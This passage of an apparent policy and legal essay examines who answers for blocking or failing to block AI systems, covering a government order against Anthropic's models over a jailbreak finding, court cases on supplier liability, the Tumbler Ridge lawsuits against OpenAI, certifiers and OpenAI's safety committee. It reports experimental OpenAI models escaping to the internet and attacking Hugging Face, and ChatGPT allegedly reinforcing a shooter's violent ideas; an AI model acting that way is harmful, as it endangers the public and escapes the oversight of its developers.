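The later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. In tests, the company found that many weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If so, the block prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and says government testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not conceded a mistake. Gold reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks as work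 "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Blame depends more on what officials knew on 12 June. They had a report from a credible company and a review by the National Security Agency, and the model's maker had itself said that its full abilities were dangerous. A pause needs much less evidence than a ban, so a small chance of serious attacks could have justified taking Fable offline for a few days. The unilateralist's curse gives some reason for doubt, since many testers had already failed to find a serious weakness. But Amazon had a demonstration that officials could check, which deserves more weight than another pessimistic opinion.

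It is easier to criticise the government for what it did not find out. The most important question in the dispute was whether weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic said it had confirmed by the evening of the order that they could, and officials could probably have checked this over a weekend. They also gave no public reason for including Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was available only to trusted partners. Anthropic could have offered to suspend Fable for a few days while both sides looked at the evidence, which would have harmed it less than the order did.

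Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Under such a scale, officials would have had to compare Fable with other models before deciding how serious the finding was.

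### Who answers for a wrongful block?

Often nobody could have guaranteed that a blocked release would go ahead, so nobody is counterfactually responsible for the loss. A more useful test is whose own decision guaranteed it. The Commerce Department guaranteed that foreign users would lose access to both models. Anthropic cut off American users too, but only because the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality. Nobody had used export controls this way before, so Anthropic can hardly be at fault for failing to prepare. The department is therefore also responsible for the American users' loss, especially if it knew that Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

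Amazon passed a warning to officials but did not block anything itself. It is Anthropic's largest investor, hosts its models and sells competing ones, so people naturally suspected its motives. But someone who passes on a warning is responsible for making it accurate and complete, and officials are responsible for what they do with it. If informants had to answer for every block that followed, fewer would come forward, and veto holders would know even less than they do now.

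Those who block a deployment can be held responsible without having to pay. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies cannot challenge decisions through the ordinary route for taking federal agencies to court, so they are left mainly with constitutional claims. A statutory process of the kind Anthropic asked for could include a right of appeal, as could the permanent body to review releases that others have proposed.

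Officials also have more reason to fear failing to block a harmful product than blocking a beneficial one, because victims can point to their injuries, while people who would have benefited from a blocked product seldom know it. Drug regulation has the same problem. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring makers to prove that new drugs worked had more than halved the number reaching patients and had harmed patients more than it helped them. Other researchers attributed much of the fall to other causes. The June shutdown was unusual because users had already had Fable for three days and knew what they were missing. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release, most of the people who went without it had never tried it.

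Anthropic and its customers bore the costs of the June order. By October the company was warning investors that similar government actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

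## When the law holds a supplier liable for not cutting off access

Anthropic had few legal ways to recover its losses from the June block. People injured by a system that nobody blocked can at least sue the developer. Suing a supplier that kept serving the developer is much harder in the United States, where the largest cloud companies are based, even if the supplier knew what the developer was doing. The US Supreme Court has decided two major cases since 2023 about companies that kept serving wrongdoers, and the companies won both.

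### No general duty to control other people

Under the common law of England, the United States and many other countries, people must take care not to injure others, but they have no general duty to stop someone else from doing so. Justice Clarence Thomas, quoted by Techdirt, gave the example of a person who watches a robbery and does not call the police, which does not make that person an accomplice. The rule resembles the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it is far more lenient towards bystanders. In most American states, an adult who watches a stranger's child drown in a shallow pond is not liable to the parents.

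An initiator whose own system does the damage gets little help from this rule. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had tested the models without adequate safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI can hardly reply that it only failed to control someone else. A compute provider whose customer's system injures people can say exactly that, unless one of the exceptions applies. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the case law that American judges often consult, includes these:

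- **A special relationship with the wrongdoer.** Parents must take reasonable care to control their young children, and prisons their inmates. In 1969 a student in California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The state's supreme court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.
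- **Supplying a dangerous thing to someone unfit to have it.** Lawyers call this negligent entrustment. In 1997 Florida's supreme court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a man it knew to be drunk, who then shot his former girlfriend.
- **Having created the danger.** Someone who does a thing innocently and later realises that it has put others at risk must take reasonable care to prevent the injury.

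Those who undertake to check a product for other people's safety can also owe a duty.

None of these fits a compute provider neatly. Courts rarely find a special relationship in an ordinary commercial contract. Negligent entrustment mostly concerns goods and what the supplier knew when it handed them over. But the Restatement has a companion rule for someone who lets an unfit person use a thing while keeping control of it, which is closer to renting out servers. The duty of someone who has created a danger fits better still, because it nearly matches the moral obligation in Unruh's case of the poisoned teapot. A provider could owe such a duty from the day it learned that a customer's system was injuring people. Its lawyers would reply that the developer created the danger and the provider only supplied electricity and chips.

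### 163,148 notices and 32 terminations

*Cox v. Sony*, the more recent of the two Supreme Court cases, was about pirated music. Cox sells internet access to millions of American customers. Record companies hired firms to detect illegal copying and send Cox notices identifying the internet address involved. Cox could match an address to an account, but if several people shared the account, it could not tell who had copied the music. Over two years it received at least 163,148 notices and cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. That is about one termination for every 5,100 notices, although many notices could concern the same account.

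The companies also had evidence of Cox's attitude to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 statute that protects internet companies from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat offenders. A Cox manager responsible for dealing with piracy had told his team to "F the DMCA", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion for more than 10,000 songs, or just under $100,000 a song. The ordinary maximum is $30,000 a song, and a higher award requires a finding of wilful infringement.

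The jury had found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from someone else's infringement while having the right and ability to supervise it. An appeals court rejected that finding in 2024 because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and earned no more from a subscriber who pirated music than from one who did not. Contributory infringement means helping someone else to infringe. The court upheld that finding, reasoning that it was enough that Cox kept supplying its service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

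On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it. In 2005 the Court had found Grokster, a file-sharing company, liable because it marketed its software to people who wanted free music.
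2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. In 1984 the Court had found Sony not liable for selling video recorders, since people could lawfully use them to record a programme and watch it later.

Cox had done neither. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy by sending warnings, suspending accounts and occasionally closing them. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) points out that these efforts counted in Cox's favour even though a court had already found its policy inadequate. The record companies argued that the 1998 protection would be pointless if providers who lacked it could ignore known pirates and still avoid liability. Thomas answered that the statute only creates defences and cannot make anyone liable.

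### When knowledge amounts to intent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability too much. She would have let copyright owners also sue for aiding and abetting, an older common-law claim against people who deliberately help a wrongdoer. Under that claim, a person can intend a result she doesn't want if she acts knowing that it is certain or almost certain to follow. Sotomayor's example, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2026), was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. That person could be liable for the shooting even if she hoped that nobody would get hurt.

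Cox was not in that position, because the record companies had not proved that it meant to help with any particular act of copying. The evidence showed at most indifference to piracy. But Sotomayor warned that internet providers now had almost no reason to act against piracy, whatever they knew about it.

The disagreement did not affect the outcome for Cox, but it could for a compute provider. Suppose a provider has proof that a customer will use its machines to attack a hospital tonight, and the provider leaves the account open. If courts followed the majority's approach outside copyright, the provider would escape liability as long as it had not encouraged the attack or built the service for such attacks. Under Sotomayor's approach, its near-certain knowledge could count as intent. A warning that a customer's model is "dangerous" would probably not be enough to make the provider liable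 under either approach.

### Twitter and the nightclub attack

The majority's narrow view had a precedent in a case about a terrorist attack. In January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to an attack. They said ISIS had used the companies' sites for years to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew it.

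In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim by relatives of an ISIS attack victim that social media companies had aided and abetted the attack. The relatives had not alleged that ISIS planned the attack on the companies' sites, that the companies gave ISIS special treatment, or that they carefully screened what users uploaded. The claim rested mainly on what Justice Thomas called "passive nonfeasance", a failure to act. The relatives also identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers once it discovered they were using its service for illegal ends. In 2025 the Court also rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided and abetted the drug cartels that used their guns.

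Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, reads the decision to mean that a company offering the same off-the-shelf service to everyone does not aid and abet the criminals who use it (*The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Others think the Court misdescribed the facts. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the Court for treating the companies as standing back and watching when their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to users. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* emphasises that Justice Jackson wrote separately to say that the decision was narrow and that its principles might not carry over to other contexts.

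Volokh's test would protect a cloud company whose customer rented a few servers with a credit card. It would protect a company much less if it had negotiated a contract for tens of thousands of chips, sent engineers to help with the training run and bought shares in the developer, because such a customer is not "just like everyone else". Suppliers are therefore least protected when they serve the largest developers, whose models are likely to be the most capable.

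Legislatures can also remove the protection. A separate American statute makes it a crime to knowingly provide services to a group the government has designated as a terrorist organisation, even if the provider does not want to further the group's violence.

### How far the copyright rule carries over

*Cox* will help AI companies in copyright disputes. If a cloud company hosts an image generator and some users produce pictures of protected characters, the copyright owners will find it harder to make the company pay for what those users did, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. The owners can still claim that the company itself infringed.

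The ruling has much less bearing on physical injury. Thomas was unwilling to expand liability for other people's infringement because judges had created it and the Copyright Act does not mention it. Someone injured by an AI system will usually sue under state law for negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but not intent. Such a claim can still fail if the supplier owed the victim no duty, and on that question *Taamneh* is the better precedent for the supplier because of what Thomas wrote about omissions. But the Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute in that case too, and state courts decide what duties their own negligence law imposes.

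A cloud company's position also differs from Cox's on the facts. Cox was notified that somebody at an address had copied a song, whereas a cloud company that is warned about a model can test the model itself. Cutting off a household deprives innocent people of the internet, but a cloud company may be able to remove one model and leave the customer's other work running. Under a law Congress passed in 1998, companies that only carry data, like Cox, can keep their protection without taking down material, but companies that store material for users must remove it after a valid complaint. A company that runs a model on its own machines is more like one that stores material.

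How a supplier charges can also affect its liability. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat fee, a part of the case that the Supreme Court did not review. Cloud companies generally charge by use, so they earn more when a customer's model produces more, including pirated work. A copyright owner could argue that this extra revenue is direct profit from infringement, at least if the copying attracts the customers.

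The table applies each claim to a compute provider that kept serving a customer after a credible warning:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Is the provider likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement | It encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it | No, if all it did was carry on |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | It profited directly and could supervise the infringer | Possibly, if its fees rise with the infringing use |
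| Aiding and abetting | It knowingly gave substantial help to the wrong | Unlikely for a standard service, more likely after special treatment |
| Negligence | It owed the victim a duty, and its carelessness caused the injury | Uncertain, because courts have yet to settle the duty |

### British Columbia's case against OpenAI

A group of lawsuits in California may show whether knowledge can create such a duty. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. It closed the account but did not tell the police, and she kept using ChatGPT through a second one. In April, Altman apologised for OpenAI's failure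 to alert the police.

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September for negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. They want the cost of a new school, among other things. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes their claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy." They allege that the staff who reviewed the user's conversations considered the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, they also allege that OpenAI's leaders refused because the case did not meet a higher threshold of "credible and imminent" danger. OpenAI confirms it judged that the case fell below its threshold for notifying the police.

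OpenAI made the model, so it is more than a veto holder. But it was in a supplier's position towards this user, because it could withdraw its service or pass on what it knew. It withdrew the service by closing one account, and the claimants argue that this was not enough. A compute provider could face the same complaint if it expelled a dangerous customer and told nobody, and the customer signed up again under another name.

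On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. One claimant, whose wife was among the dead, had relied on the therapist's duty to protect third parties. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It also argued that the US Constitution protects the conversations as speech, and that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a product. (European Union law now treats software as a product.) OpenAI added that from November 2025 the account's use had fallen to about three messages a day, from about 30, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

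The comparison with a therapist has some merit. If the reviewers did conclude that the user was a credible danger, they made the kind of judgement that triggers a therapist's duty. But a therapist has professional training and knows the patient personally, while OpenAI's staff had only text from one of a vast number of users. California's current statute also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against victims they could reasonably identify, so it matters whether the messages mentioned the school. Privacy is a weaker excuse because, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's own policy allowed but did not require it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

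The aiding-and-abetting claim has to overcome *Taamneh*. The claimants' best answer is that ChatGPT did more than carry messages, because it allegedly reinforced the user's violent ideas. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has described ChatGPT's responses to the user as a central issue. A company whose model responded to a killer is in a different position from one that only rented out the servers, so a victory for British Columbia would not automatically extend to compute providers.

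No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. On 3 December Corley ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions, which include advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On 17 December she will hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. The choice of court matters to the families because Canadian law limits damages for pain and suffering to about C$470,000, and relatives of a wrongfully killed child can often recover nothing under British Columbia law, as the families' lawyers explained in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

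Even if OpenAI owed a duty, the claimants would have to show that breaking it caused the deaths. Bosnia won no compensation over Srebrenica because it lacked similar proof. In a negligence case, a court must consider what the police would probably have done if, eight months before the shooting, they had received a report about an account whose user never named a target.

### The economic case for making suppliers pay

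Economists of law start from a different question, which is what rule would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined liability for third parties who can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve misleading accounts. He thought that this gatekeeper liability was likely to work only under four conditions, which a compute provider meets to varying degrees:

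1. Practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves. This is true of anonymous criminals and foreign governments, but less so of a large American developer that a court can order to pay.
2. Gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act. A provider has a reputation to protect, but it loses revenue by refusing a customer, and it may own part of the developer.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the wrong reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier. Interchangeable clouds can do this only together, if the same rule binds them all and no foreign cloud will take the customer.
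4. The law can induce gatekeepers to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost. For a compute provider, this is true of customers' identities and very large training runs. Detecting the misuse of a finished model is much harder, since a request to find flaws in software looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

A related principle places liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to a case where an AI system gives a user false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that developers and deployers are usually best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, and that the user may be best placed to prevent deliberate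 misuse. On this view, liability would not fall first on chip makers or compute providers in either case.

The argument for acting at the chip and cloud stages is mainly that rules are easier to enforce there. Few companies control the supply of chips, a buyer can be denied them, and their power can be measured. Large training runs can often be detected, sometimes from satellite images. But a chip maker cannot tell a medical researcher from a weapons designer after the sale, so making it pay for everything its chips later do would mostly reduce the supply of chips. It makes more sense to hold it liable for selling to a buyer it should have refused. A cloud company can respond more precisely, by cutting off a single customer.

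A developer may not take the cheapest precaution unless its supplier is liable. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $90 million of harm, and the developer could find out for certain by spending $2 million on tests. The expected harm is $9 million, so the tests are well worth the money. But a developer with only $15 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1.5 million. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the tests. A large compute provider that had to pay for the harm would face the full expected loss of $9 million. It could refuse to host the system until the developer had done the tests, without learning to do them itself.

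### Too much blocking, too little privacy

A liable supplier may block too much, because it must pay for harm it fails to block, while other people bear most of the loss when it blocks wrongly. Suppose the supplier would earn $1 million from hosting a system and would have to pay for all $90 million of harm. It would then refuse to host any system with more than about a 1.1% chance of causing that harm (1 ÷ 90), although blocking is better for society only above 10%.

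Lower damages would reduce the problem. If the provider had to pay only $10 million, its threshold would be 10% too, but the victims would need to recover the other $80 million from the developer. Courts would also struggle to calculate the right amount for a real system. It would be more practical to hold suppliers liable only for negligence, so that a provider that took reasonable care pays nothing even when harm follows. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. That reason applies at least as strongly to their suppliers, who are further from the harm.

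A statute could go further and list the steps that protect a provider, as Congress did for copyright in 1998. The lesson from Sotomayor's complaint about *Cox* is that such a protection changes behaviour only if companies without it face a real risk of having to pay.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with liability. A provider that must detect misuse has a reason to read its customers' data, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets such as training techniques. Lawmakers could limit liability to cases in which the provider received a specific and credible warning or neglected simple checks, such as confirming a customer's identity. That would avoid constant surveillance, but warnings can accumulate quickly, as Cox's 163,148 notices suggest, and a competitor might send false ones. The customer would need a chance to respond before losing access, except in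 an emergency.

Liability based on actual knowledge also gives companies a reason not to investigate risks, much as Rosen's view of blame does. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge account because it screens conversations and had staff review the flagged ones. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. Judging companies by what a competent one would have known removes part of the incentive to avoid finding out. Ramakrishnan doubts that better liability rules can remove all of it, because developers will still fear that any risk they investigate will become evidence against them. He wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers are investigating risks.

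Customers can also leave. Curl and Rozenshtein expect some developers to move to countries with laxer rules, and some governments to build their own clouds to escape American oversight. Neither is quick or cheap while the most advanced chips are scarce, and the export rule of November 2026 restricts some of the foreign data centres these developers might use. These obstacles will matter less if developers learn to build dangerous systems with much less computing power. They already matter less for running finished models, which takes far fewer machines than training.

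Finally, Curl and Rozenshtein worry that officials with broad authority to cut off computing power could use that authority against companies they dislike. Liability carries less of this risk than a power to order shutdowns, since a court hears both sides before anyone has to pay. But a provider that fears an expensive lawsuit may drop a controversial customer before a court hears any case, and the customer may have no claim if the contract allowed the provider to end service.

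## When checking is the actor's job: boards, certifiers, auditors and regulators

A compute provider that never promised to check its customers' systems may well owe nothing to the people those systems injure. A certifier or safety committee can't so easily disclaim responsibility, because its job is to look for danger. Courts in several countries have held that taking on the task of protecting people can create a duty of care to them. Private certifiers have sometimes had to pay as a result, but company directors and governments have mostly avoided paying the people who were hurt.

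### How an offer to check creates a duty

American lawyers call this rule negligent undertaking. According to the *Restatement of Torts*, it applies to anyone who performs a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that other people need that service for their protection. If the actor performs it carelessly and one of those people suffers physical harm, the actor can be liable in any of three situations:

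1. Its carelessness increased the risk.
2. It had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
3. The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on it.

Suppose a compute provider agrees to run a developer's safety tests, and the developer relies on this and runs none of its own. The provider has probably taken over the developer's duty. If it runs the tests carelessly and the system injures someone, the victim has a much stronger claim against it than against a provider that only rented out machines.

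Courts disagree about how far the rule extends. In the mid-1980s a man in New Jersey and a child in California caught HIV from blood transfusions. Both infections led to lawsuits against the American Association of Blood Banks, a private body that set standards for blood banks and inspected them but supplied no blood. New Jersey's supreme court held in 1996 that the association owed the patient a duty of care, partly because blood banks and governments followed its lead, but a California appeals court held in 1999 that it owed the child no such duty.

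California's supreme court had also read the rule narrowly, in a 1998 case about breast implants. Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicones for Dow Corning, an implant maker that it half owned. Women who said the implants had made them ill argued that Dow Chemical had undertaken to protect them. The court disagreed, largely because the research was general and Dow Chemical had not done it to establish that implants were safe. An AI company that publishes research on model safety could make the same argument, but it would be harder for a reviewer that had examined the system that did the harm.

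Plaintiffs have begun to use the rule against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists negligent undertaking as the last of seven claims, and its defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

### Does checking more mean paying more?

If checking creates a duty, a company may decide that it is safer not to check. Two defamation rulings gave early online services the same reason not to review the material they carried. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, which did not review the material, was not liable for a libel it knew nothing about. In 1995 a state court held that Prodigy, a competitor, could be liable as a publisher because it screened its message boards and advertised that it did. Congress reversed the Prodigy result the following year.

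Something similar happened in Illinois to insurers that inspected workplaces to reduce accidents. In 1964 the state's supreme court held that one of them could be liable after a construction hoist fell and killed several workers. The legislature then gave such insurers immunity.

The invented case shows how strong the incentive not to check can be. Suppose one system in ten is harmful, and a compute provider volunteers to review every system before hosting it. It misses 30% of the harmful ones, so its reviews reduce the expected harm from $9 million per system to $2.7 million. If half of the misses are due to carelessness and the provider must pay for those, it can expect to pay $1.35 million per system. A competitor that does no reviews would owe nothing, although the systems it hosts do more than three times as much damage on average. If each system earns the provider $1 million, it is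 better off not checking.

This problem is smaller than it looks, at least where courts apply the three conditions strictly. A voluntary review on top of the developer's own tests does not increase the risk compared with no review, and it does not take over the developer's duty. The remaining condition is reliance, which the reviewer can reduce by stating in writing that the developer must still run its own tests and by not advertising the review to users. A reviewer is most exposed to liability when its approval replaces somebody else's check, which is also when a careless review does the most damage.

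### The breast-implant certificates

The closest precedent for an AI certifier is probably the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. More than 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 and the company collapsed. A court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. PIP had no money to compensate the women, so many of them sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system.

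Under EU law, PIP could not sell the implants without an assessment by a "notified body", a private certifier that a government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

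Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a certifier's duties were, and the EU court answered in February 2017:

- A certifier has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the products or examine the manufacturer's business records.
- Once it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
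- Certification exists to protect the patients who use the product, but national law decides whether a careless certifier has to compensate them.

Schmitt lost because the German courts found no sign that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence. But in another PIP case in 2020, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable for patients' injuries and sent the case back for a new hearing.

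A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Lawyers for the women had argued that PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud, because the company bought too little approved silicone to fill the implants it sold.

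TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants. The EU court's ruling partly supports this, because it allows a certifier to trust the manufacturer's documents until there is a warning. Courts in two countries disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless in its visits to the factory.

### Certifiers under the EU AI Act

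The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on the same kind of certifier, but only for a minority of the systems it regulates. Developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring or credit scoring. The Act requires outside certification mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need a certificate, such as many medical devices. It doesn't require certification for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

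The EU court's reasoning about PIP would probably apply to AI certifiers, because the AI Act is also meant to protect people's health and safety and also leaves claims against certifiers to national law. An AI certifier would then have to investigate if, for example, hospitals reported errors that the developer's test results did not predict, but it would not have to assume that the developer was lying. The Act requires certifiers to carry liability insurance, so legislators evidently expected some claims.

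An AI certifier will also find it harder than TÜV Rheinland did to say that it saw only paperwork. The AI Act gives it access to the training and test data, lets it run its own tests and, if these are not enough, lets it examine the trained model. A court could reasonably ask why the certifier had not used these powers. But the Act requires only periodic audits, whereas the EU responded to the PIP scandal by requiring unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

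A certifier can still block a system after reviewing it, because it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. Certificates last up to four or five years, so a certifier that learns of a danger in the second year is in much the same position as a compute provider that learns of one while hosting a system.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can halt

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an unusually well-documented veto. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities in the state and could have objected, which might have blocked the reorganisation. He agreed not to object in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's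 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which included guarantees about the committee's power to block AI models.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. The agreement gives it these powers:

- It oversees and reviews the company's safety and security processes for developing and deploying models.
- The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over company actions in this area.
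- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same restriction applies to decisions by the committee's members.

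This rule still lets the committee consider the harm a wrongful block would do. If a delayed model would have helped doctors diagnose patients, the committee can count the patients' loss, because they are part of the humanity that the mission is supposed to benefit, but not OpenAI's lost revenue. The distinction is easy to blur, because a manager can always argue that the mission depends on the company's income.

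The agreement is less clear about what happens before a release. The committee's oversight covers development, and its approval right seems to as well, but the only halt the agreement mentions is stopping a release. It does not explicitly say that the committee can stop a training run or a test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

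The committee has used its power. According to Not For Private Gain, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had resisted. This is a better record than that of the Deployment Safety Board in India, though the details of the two delays are not public.

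Critics mainly doubt the committee's independence. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same safety information as the company's directors. Most of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September 2026, he became the second of its 11 directors who is not also on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. When the deal was announced, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

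The other doubt is whether the committee has enough staff. Not For Private Gain found that the committee consists of part-time directors and found no public evidence that anyone works for it full time. Such a committee would depend on the company's managers for nearly everything it knows. But the agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. So if the committee missed a danger because it had too few staff, a judge should ask whether it had requested more.

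### The directors' duty to watch

Both the Foundation and the company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to oversee what their corporation does. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over allegations that included illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In approving a settlement in 1996, a Delaware court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed. Delaware's supreme court confirmed in 2006 that directors break the duty in either of two ways:

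- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention.

In both cases the directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, which makes these claims very hard to win.

Courts have become somewhat more willing to let claims against directors proceed when a company's main product can kill people. Three people died in 2015 after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that was contaminated with listeria. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety. The company argued that it had followed the government's food safety rules. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court ruled that following those rules did not show that the directors themselves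 had tried to monitor safety, and it let the case proceed. Two years later a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 Max, which killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

The settlement money went to Boeing, because directors owe this duty to the corporation and shareholders who enforce it sue on the corporation's behalf. The families of the dead received nothing from the settlement. The rule gives directors a reason to ask about safety, but injured people outside the company cannot sue under it.

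It is also limited for AI, because the successful cases mostly concern breaches of the law, and Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for taking a lawful business risk that turned out badly. Releasing a dangerous model may be lawful. California's AI safety law, SB 53, narrows this gap by penalising large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. A board that knew its company was ignoring its framework would be at greater risk of liability than one that had approved a risky but lawful release.

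The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders who could sue its directors. The 2025 agreement states that the directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public who are supposed to benefit. But members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's duties, and enforcement is mainly the job of attorneys general.

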